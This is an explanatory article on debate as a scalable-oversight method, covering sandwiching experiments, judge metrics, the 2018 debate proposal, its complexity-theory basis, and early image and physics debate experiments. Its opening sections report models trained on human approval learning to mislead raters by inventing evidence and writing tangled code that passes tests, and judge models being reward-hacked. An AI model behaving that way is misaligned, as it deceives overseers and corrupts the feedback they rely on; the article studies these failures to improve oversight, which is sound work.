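# Debate as scalable oversight: experiments with AI debaters in place of domain experts

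## Supervising work the supervisor cannot check

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, or one attacks an answer the other has given. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides who is right, and each debater is rewarded in training for winning. When debate was proposed in 2018, no AI system could argue well enough in words to try it on hard questions, so the first experimenters had knowledgeable people play the debaters. Language models have since replaced them.

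Debate is one method of *scalable oversight*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term for supervision that stays reliable as models reach and then exceed human-level performance. This supervision may be labels, reward signals or critiques. Google DeepMind calls much the same thing "amplified oversight". Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the need for it with an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would take a very long time to check one contract, and training requires judgments on a great many. If a second AI picks out a few lines that look wrong, the lawyer only has to judge those lines.

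### How ratings become rewards

A language model first learns to predict text. That alone does not make it answer questions helpfully or correctly, so developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare the model's answers. Having people rate every answer produced during training would be impractical, so developers train another model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for instance, computes the reward from eight verdicts by a judge model on whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, so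 six verdicts in favour give a reward of 0.75.

The correct answer, or *ground truth*, affects this training loop only through the rater. A rater who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will reward whatever looks right, and training will then produce more of it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much training on human approval teaches models to mislead their raters. The models were trained to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then checked outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, they approved of outputs more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the question-answering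 set-ups and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write tangled programs that still passed the few tests a rater would think to run. People spent slightly longer checking the programs from after training, so the result was not due to raters making less effort. When the same team rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, so the reward was the cause. The models were small and the raters hurried, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere, but the mechanism requires only that raters miss some kinds of error more than others.

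An AI rater has the same weakness. In Kenton and colleagues' comparison runs, where a weaker model judged solutions without debate, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or *judge hacking* when the reward is a judge's verdict. A developer without the ground truth would see only the rising reward and could not tell when to stop training.

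A rater also does more harm by approving a wrong answer than by rejecting a correct one, which only withholds a reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning in the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals with the difficulty of checking answers after training, when a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

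### How a rebuttal can help

Suppose a judge who cannot program has to decide whether a short program finds the largest number in a list. The first debater says it does, explaining that the program keeps a "best so far", which starts at zero, and replaces it whenever it meets a bigger number. Given 3, 8 and 5 it returns 8, and given 40, 2 and 17 it returns 40. This sounds convincing to the judge, who would probably accept it if there were no opponent. The second debater replies that the program fails on the list −4, −7. Neither number is bigger than zero, so the program returns zero, which isn't in the list.

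The judge still cannot program but does not need to, because the dispute has narrowed to whether zero appears in a list of two numbers. A dispute can also narrow this way when the critic is wrong. If the second debater had claimed that the program fails whenever a number occurs twice, the first could have walked the judge through the list 5, 5. The best so far goes from zero to 5, the second 5 is no bigger, and the program correctly returns 5.

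Debate works in this example largely because the flaw fits into one line, the honest debater found it, and the judge could recognise it immediately. Debate works as a training method only if such cases are common enough to make honesty the better way to win, which experimenters have to find out.

### Testing with answers the judge does not have

In debate experiments, the judge must not know the right answer, or there would be nothing to test, but someone else must know it to say whether the judge decided correctly. This requirement is awkward because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

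Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this problem called "sandwiching". She began with GPT-3, a language model trained on a vast amount of writing about illness, which could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on the internet but tended to imitate them. Cotra suggested choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgments, using the model and any other tools that help. For example, people who cannot code might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people fluent in only one language might try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could.

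In the version that Bowman and colleagues set out, non-experts work on the model until they are satisfied with it, and experts take no part until they examine the result at the end. If the result falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They hope to find a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, because nobody could check the work of a model that was better than every expert.

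Bowman's team at Anthropic also ran a first, simplified experiment. Participants chatted with an AI assistant, without training any model, and then answered multiple-choice questions. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects, and the rest from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each story, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The results below are in percentages, except for calibration errors, which are in percentage points.

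| | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: calibration error | QuALITY: accuracy | QuALITY: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

People and model together did better than either alone, but still fell short of the experts. The experiment was small, with results from four people on each task answering 100 questions per condition. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group for doing too well unaided, because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not. The experiment showed that suitable tasks exist and that an unreliable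 model can help people with them. It did not test debate, and the researchers did not consider plain conversation good enough for supervising stronger systems.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. Users without software expertise steer a strong model towards a document that fits their intentions, and an expert who did not help produce the document rates how well it does so.

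### Making a judge who knows less

Sandwiching experiments on debate have made the judge a non-expert in two ways. One is to create an *information gap* by giving the debaters a text or other evidence that the judge cannot see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. General knowledge was of little use because the stories were invented. Judges usually had little idea which of the two answers was correct before the arguments began, giving each a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates.

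An *ability gap* is a difference in skill between debaters and a judge who see the same material. The judge is usually a weaker model. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues used, the debater could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles unaided and the judge could solve 12.5%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a range of weaker models and people with no expertise in the subject judge debates by a single strong model. They asked every judge for an answer before and after the debate, so that judges who were right all along would not count as a success for debate.

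Debate experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text or by using a weaker model as judge, but neither method quite reproduces the gap between human supervisors and future AI systems. According to Google DeepMind's safety plan, hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact and makes it clear what the debaters know and the judge doesn't. But future systems will probably also reason and persuade better than their judges, which hiding a text does not simulate. Success in this design may also show only that the debaters found the right quotation. Using a weaker model as judge captures more of the difference in skill, but that model may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and the gap between a small model and a large one may not resemble the gap between a person and a superhuman system. Researchers therefore can't simply average the results from the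 two designs.

Debate experiments also need tasks of suitable difficulty. Debate doesn't help on easy tasks, where ordinary ratings work well enough, or on very hard ones, where the debaters have nothing useful to say. The suitable range of difficulty shifts as models improve. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for questions whose answers a program could check and found that most of the available collections were either too easy for current models or unreliably marked.

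### What to measure

The most common measure is the judge's accuracy, the share of verdicts that agree with the ground truth. Guessing between two answers yields 50%, and an accuracy figure means little without knowing how the same judge does without the debate. Accuracy can also mislead when most solutions are correct. If a model's solutions are right three times in four, a judge who approves everything scores 75% without giving any information about which solutions are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore score the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and average the two, and Kenton and colleagues use a correlation between verdict and truth, which a judge cannot raise by always saying yes.

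*Calibration* is how well a judge's confidence matches their accuracy. A perfectly calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers group verdicts by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with its actual accuracy, and average the differences. Accuracy and calibration need not improve together. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, help from the model raised accuracy on both the exam questions and the stories, but calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points on the exam questions while falling from 17 to 7 on the stories. When the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. An overseer who is wrong but 99% confident will go ahead with a high-stakes decision that one aware of their own uncertainty could put off.

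*Proposer accuracy* is the share of a model's proposed answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. Training is meant to raise this share, but an experiment without training can at most suggest that it would. Julian Michael, who led the hidden-story experiments, pointed out in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that existing studies had mostly shown supervisors becoming more accurate, whereas the aim is for supervision to make models more accurate.

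A judge that is accurate in a fixed test may not provide a good training signal. The test measures how well the judge handles the current debaters, but training pushes them toward whatever wins. A judge with 85% accuracy whose errors all favour long, confident answers could train a model less well than one with 75% accuracy whose errors are random, because random errors slow learning without biasing it. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the judge's performance and the model's accuracy separately throughout training. In their RLAIF and debate runs, they use the ground truth for scoring but not in the reward.

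### The other "debate"

A larger and mostly separate literature uses "debate" differently. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and usually vote after a few rounds. The models work together to improve the answer, with no reward for winning and no weaker judge to supervise them.

Discussion among models has a modest record. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared it with a plain majority vote among models that never see each other's answers. Across seven benchmarks, one copy of a small model averaged 72.1% accuracy, while five copies averaged 73.8% with the best form of discussion and 76.9% with a vote. Much of the vote's lead came from arithmetic, and discussion was slightly ahead on medical questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion has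 only a slight average advantage over voting.

Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on a mathematical model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, adds the answers it receives to the tally, and draws its next answer in proportion. If *p*ₜ is the weight that an agent gives to the correct answer after round *t*, the expected value of *p*ₜ, given everything up to the previous round, is *p*ₜ₋₁. For example, an agent at 0.6 among similar peers receives the correct answer from about six in ten of them, so it stays at 0.6 on average. In this model, discussion can change individual agents' answers, but it does not move the group towards the correct answer on average.

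That result does not carry over to debate before a judge, because it depends on agents counting one another's answers. In the example of the faulty program, the judge heard one debater on each side, so there was no majority. The two kinds of debate also differ in how they can measure success. One measure in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) is the share of agents that converge on the majority answer, which can be wrong.

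## 2018: the proposal that two AIs argue before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), by three researchers at the AI company OpenAI, addressed tasks that people cannot supervise directly. A model can learn some tasks, such as labelling a picture, by imitating a person. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can recognise a good one, so a model can learn from people's ratings of its attempts. Ratings fail when an answer has a flaw too subtle for people to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but it might be wrong, and then somebody would have to point that out, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed letting this exchange continue until a person can judge who is right.

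### The rules

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing".
5. Each debater receives a reward for winning and an equal penalty for losing.

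The last step makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against, and debaters with a shared interest could settle on consistent but false statements. In a zero-sum game, a debater always gains by exposing the other's falsehood. But a losing debater also has a reason to gamble on a misleading argument, much as a player who is behind in the board game Go starts a risky fight. A judge who gave graded scores instead of a win or loss might reduce this incentive.

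Training would use *self-play*, in which one model plays both sides. The Go program AlphaZero learned this way, so it always faced an equally strong opponent. As in RLHF, a reward model would replace human judges in most of the training debates. After training, the model can stop at step 2 and give its answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge may have changed sides at every turn, and the debate ends only when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the verdict. The debaters follow one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments instead of listing all the merits of both places. If both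 are strong debaters, the way that line ends is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can judge which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score. This depends on debaters sticking to their line. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska, and should lose.

### Why honesty might win

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis to test, since it may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. They hoped it would follow that both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every *Nash equilibrium* of the debate game, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. They also hoped that ordinary training would come close to such an equilibrium,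 and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures.

The claim assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. It also assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, which became a serious problem once researchers considered debaters with limited computing power. Training might also cycle between honesty and lying, because two debaters that have both become honest get no practice at refuting lies and may lose the skill. The first one to lie again then wins for a while. Practice against older versions of the model sometimes prevents this.

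The judge has to be able to settle the small dispute that remains at the end. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice names the line that she says contains the first mistake. Bob replies that the line follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. Perhaps they agree that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, but Alice denies that free functors are therefore unique. A judge who does not know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. Alice also cannot go on to dispute the earlier statements one after another, because she has already committed to where the *first* mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and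 they left open whether people are good at checking logic in words they do not understand.

People also tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, so a judge who believes Alice's false opening statement may not listen to any rebuttal. The rules require judges to treat one exposed falsehood as decisive, even if another of the same debater's points moved them. Competitive debating, by contrast, penalises a speaker for leaving any argument unanswered. Debates between AIs can be short only if attacking one point is enough. This is a problem when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, and Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only the overstated ones.

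Some questions will be too hard to settle in any debate of reasonable length. The judge should then reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can defend the admission. Otherwise, a debater could win every debate by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues supported their hopes with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. The argument replaces the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that outputs yes or no, runs in *polynomial time*, and never makes a mistake within that limit. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of length 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

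Working alone, *H* can decide the questions in the class P, which a polynomial-time program can answer. If a single helper can give *H* a piece of evidence *x*, *H* can decide the questions in the class NP, where a "yes" always has evidence that is quick to check. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbours match, because a colouring may be hard to find but is easy to check. Irving and colleagues compare this with training on human ratings, where the model may find a solution that nobody else could, but a person has to be able to recognise it.

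Debate adds an opponent. Alice offers *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and Alice wins if *H* accepts. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when there is some *x* such that *H* sides with her on question *q* whatever Bob replies. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play on both sides decides every question in PSPACE. This is the class of questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the calculation may run for exponentially many steps.

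Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* traces the mathematics behind the proposal, the equivalence of debate and PSPACE, to work by Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. Irving and colleagues added the idea of using it to train AI systems.

A small example shows how a judge can settle a calculation without doing it. Alice claims there are 12 prime numbers from 0 to 31, but there are 11. Under the rules, she must split her claim into two halves that add up to 12, and Bob then picks the half he says is false.

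| Alice's disputed claim | Her split | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 primes in 0–31 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 | 6 and 5 | 16–31 |
| 6 primes in 16–31 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 | 3 and 2 | 24–31 |
| 3 primes in 24–31 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 | 0 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 1 prime in 24–27 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 | 0 and 0 | 26–27 |
| 1 prime in 26–27 | 26 is not prime, 27 is prime | neither is prime | 27 |

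The judge sees that 27 is 3 × 9, and Alice loses. She could have put the error somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves had to add up to her total, so at least one was false at every split. Bob could dispute a false one each time until a single number was left. Had she said 11 and given the true count at each split, Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about one number. The judge did five additions and tested one number. Each doubling of the range adds one split, so a range of about a million numbers needs 20 splits.

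The same halving works for any long calculation that proceeds by fixed steps. Alice states the results at the midpoint and the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. The method fails when the steps involve chance. In a simulated weather forecast, Alice can choose the random disturbances so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is very improbable. Irving and colleagues had no natural debate for such cases. It is also unclear whether the method works when evidence combines in more complicated ways than addition.

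They called this an analogy. No trainable model will play perfectly on every problem in PSPACE, and human judges make mistakes. But the argument shows that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what the debaters can be trained to do.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge who can settle a debate might still have to read an impractical amount of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must look at to be sure of the right verdict. They call this number *debate query complexity*.

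A method called cross-examination replaces the repeated halving. Alice writes out her whole calculation at once, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose the calculation is a circuit of *m* gates, each performing a simple logical operation on two bits. The judge reads log₂ *m* bits to identify the gate Bob means, then one bit for the gate's output according to Alice and two for its inputs. For a calculation with a million gates, the judge therefore reads about 23 bits.

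The debaters can also cross-examine the judge's own reasoning. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice can write out the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for every question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put the figure at around 20 for a question a million bits long, which is the minimum if the answer depends on every bit. By their formula, a debate whose original judge needed a trillion gates would require reading only about 43 bits.

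A precedent, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), proves that a judge who checks a debate at random places needs to read only a constant number of its bits, however long the debate is. That number excludes bits read from the question, and the judge has some chance of missing a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the question's bits too, and show that random checking then barely reduces the number the judge must read.

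These results concern only the judge's time. Alice's transcript is as long as the calculation, Bob has to find the error in it, and the proofs assume that both have unlimited computing power. The judge's one check must also be correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows, for debaters with limited computing power, that when the check relies on a person's fallible judgement, an argument takes a lot of work to verify if it fails whenever any one of its many supporting claims is false. Nobody knows yet whether debates between language models come close to the logarithmic figure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem.

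### Pixels in place of arguments

Lacking language models that could argue, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the image and the judge did not. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen four or six. Irving and colleagues assigned the roles because if an honest debater can beat every liar, honesty is the winning strategy. In one version, both debaters had to name their digit at the start, and the honest debater succeeded on an image only by beating all nine possible lies. In the other version, the liar named no digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. The table gives the percentage of images on which the judge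 chose the right digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, both name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the explanation that an image usually contains more pixels that support the truth than pixels that support any particular lie. In one game the liar claimed that a 5 was a 6 and revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater answered with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. Naming a digit first makes lying much harder, because the honest debater knows what to rule out and the liar cannot switch from a 6 to an 8 halfway through. It also reduces the judge's task to a choice between two digits. The middle column is therefore the stricter comparison with random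 pixels, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases. The gains there are smaller, at 11.5 and 15 points.

The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink on them. The easiest way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, and the honest debater was not allowed to do that.

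The experiment left most of the proposal untested. The debaters did not use language, so they could not make false statements, explain anything or answer objections. They could only select true evidence, which might still mislead. The judge was a classifier with none of a person's prejudices or common sense. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations of the game against the actual judge. The results therefore give some evidence about near-perfect play but do not show whether training would produce it.

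### The image experiment repeated

Random pixels were also a weak baseline. A single adviser who picked the most informative pixels would beat them too, so the 2018 results do not show what the opponent contributed. Experiments in 2026 added a comparison with *consultancy*, in which one adviser makes a case to the judge and nobody replies. *my personal research agenda version 1*, an online research plan, reports a small test on MNIST in which debate reached about 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image, and consultancy reached about 90%.

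A larger repeat the same year used digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. It also used a second version of each set, altered to remove the simplest visual cues. The judge saw four of each image's 36 squares. The adviser and the first debater could each name any answer, and each chose the one the judge was most likely to accept. The main measure was therefore proposer accuracy, which is how often the adviser or first debater named the correct answer.

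When the judge was trained beforehand on random squares, as in 2018, debate was more accurate than the adviser on all six sets of images, by between 4.8 and 22.9 percentage points. The adviser's answers had become less accurate as its search became more powerful, because it found the rare combinations of squares that fool the judge. In a debate, an opponent chooses half the squares, which disrupts those combinations. But averaging the judge's scores over every possible choice of four squares, with no debaters, worked about as well as debate. It gave the right answer for 93.5% of the ordinary digits, compared with 95.3% for debate, and for 94.7% of the altered digits, compared with 93.3% for debate.

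Debate's lead disappeared when the judge was given the answers the debaters or adviser had named and learned from the games as they were played. On the ordinary digits, consultancy then reached 94.4%, and debate reached between 88.3% and 94.1% depending on the rules. Irving and colleagues had deliberately kept their judge fixed because a judge that learns during the games needs the correct answers, which debate is meant to do without. The argument for training it anyway is that the theory assumes a judge who lacks time, whereas the 2018 judge's weakness was that it treated pixels chosen to persuade it as a random sample.

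On this evidence, the opponent's main contribution in the pixel game is to protect a naive judge from manipulation. That would be useful, since real judges are also naive in some ways, but it is not the benefit we would expect from the complexity argument. The pixel game may be unable to show that benefit, because a debater who can only uncover parts of a picture cannot take over any of the judge's reasoning. In the prime-counting example, the debaters did nearly all the work and left the judge one easy check.

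### A version with words

Irving and colleagues did try debate in words, with people in every role. Two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. They could say anything, true or false, and each could reveal one pixel per debate. If Alice falsely said that a certain point was green, her opponent Bob could expose her by revealing that pixel, so not revealing it amounted to admitting that she was right.

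In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle on the image surrounds the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the image shows a dog, has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then needs another lie that fits everything he has said. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal.

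The researchers played this game informally at OpenAI, and the honest side usually won. They generally had to limit how quickly the judge could ask questions to give the liar a fair chance, because inventing a detailed and consistent lie is hard. They published no formal results, and identifying a cat in a photograph doesn't require expertise. To study questions that do, they recommended more debates between people, in subjects where the debaters have far more time, information or expertise than the judge.

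## 2019–2020: human experts as stand-ins for AI debaters

No language model could hold a serious debate in 2019, but one of the main uncertainties about debate was how human judges would behave. Honesty is a winning strategy if judges drop a false belief once a debater exposes it, but if they cling to the belief, a debater does better to flatter them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed studying this without waiting for better models, by having people play both debaters. Designers of computer interfaces had long used a similar technique, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a person plays the part of a program that doesn't exist yet, though that person is hidden and the human debaters didn't need to be. An all-human debate involves no machine learning, so it is an experiment in social science. In an announcement of the same name, Irving and Askell wrote that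 OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this research.

Debate is also easier to act out with people than some rival proposals, which split a question into many small parts and give each part to a helper who can't see the rest. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's later debate experiments, told Filan (2021) that a question split into 30 parts would take 30 people. A debate needs only three people because it follows a single line of argument.

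### A threshold for judges

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies, and so to work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Judges who can follow an argument and adjust when someone points out a bias could reach correct verdicts on questions far beyond their unaided ability. But judges who readily accept anything that confirms a prejudice would reward debaters for appealing to that prejudice.

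Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If 11 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Nobody has a comparable formula for debate. Irving and Askell offered the threshold only as an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above or below it. There might instead be a wide middle range where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

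They took some hope from research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved other forecasters' predictions. Perhaps researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. This would help only if skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, because AI debaters will eventually argue about subjects on which nobody can test the judge.

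### Why the debaters had to be experts

Irving and Askell wanted debaters who were experts in some domain and a judge who was a layperson, because a debate cannot give the judge knowledge that neither debater has, and if the judge knew as much as the debaters, the experimenters could ask the judge directly. The expertise could be in science or law, but also in cricket, a hobby or the customs of a particular town.

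The question also needs a known right answer and at least one wrong answer that sounds plausible. The complete argument for the right answer must be too long to fit into the debate, or the honest debater could write it out and ignore the opponent. The judge must also be able to check at least some of what the debaters claim. For example, a debate can't settle how a coin landed if only the debaters saw it.

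Human liars may also give themselves away through tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to invent something. A judge who notices these clues will get the right answer for a reason that would not apply to an AI. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of the clues. Experimenters also need enough questions, debaters and judges to draw statistical conclusions and, ideally, realistic subjects and some questions on which people have known biases. Irving and Askell doubted that any single experiment could meet all these requirements, because suitable people and agreed answers are hardest to find for realistic questions.

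The debaters' skill at the game also matters, because the experiment is meant to show whether honesty is the *winning* strategy. If randomly chosen debaters do better when they are honest, that may only mean they have not yet learned to lie well.

### Two debates about computer science

Irving and Askell had already tried a few informal expert debates at OpenAI on theoretical computer science. One was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The layperson judging the debate believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but didn't know what the judge was thinking.

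In the next debate, the judge could interrupt with questions. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve *satisfiability*, the problem of whether any setting of a logic circuit's *N* inputs makes it output "true". Both debaters believed the number of steps grows exponentially with *N*, but one argued that it is only about *N*² and credited this to Shor's algorithm, which is real but solves a different problem. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and was otherwise free to lie.

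After many detours, the honest debater used the quotation to establish that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. In quantum mechanics, a probability is the square of a quantity called an amplitude. The liar's method moved some amount from one amplitude to another, which generally breaks the rule. For instance, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 have squares that add up to 1, but moving 0.1 between them gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 0.98. The liar answered that a later step corrects the total. The honest debater replied that the laws of physics have to hold before that step too, and they then reached the word limit.

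Every judge, including several who saw only the transcript, identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell included the debate as an illustration and warned readers not to treat it as data. Nobody had proved the right answer, so it was partly a matter of expert opinion.

### The physics debates

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a more sustained series of experiments that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People with a good understanding of physics debated problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, counterintuitive puzzles that need little calculation. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube melts, and confuses people by including a large air bubble in the ice. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the ice melts into that same weight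 of water.

The team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong and that debaters could answer from understanding. A question about a Slinky, the toy spring, turned out not to qualify. Videos clearly showed what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation for it.

The team had first planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters, and crowd workers from the website Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The team would compare these verdicts with the answers workers gave before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, and the team then brought in very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

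The team then gave up the statistical comparisons and set a simpler target. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide, and everyone involved should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. When debates missed this target, the team looked for the reason, changed the rules and tried again.

### Pinning down the liar

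Free-form debate let liars avoid answering questions. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The liar replied by asking what "varying" meant and adding a new question. Judges lost track of who had answered what. A liar could also break the problem down in a misleading way at the start and then say only true things within that framework, so the honest debater ended up attacking the liar's argument instead of making their own.

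The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. Each debater wrote an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, at the same time as the other, and then both wrote objections to each other's arguments. Each debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections became the whole subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate on the last round alone. This resembles the prime-counting game from 2018, in which Bob disputes one half of Alice's range and then half of that half.

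Physics is less precise than counting, however, and a 250-character argument can easily be ambiguous. One debater argued that when air escapes from a melting iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If the opponent denied that the displacement increases, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the remaining ice without the air, which does displace more. If the opponent instead denied that the water would spill, the debater could say that it meant the ice and air together. Each step is defensible under one of these meanings, but neither meaning supports both steps. Opponents could not reliably make this clear to a judge within the character limit.

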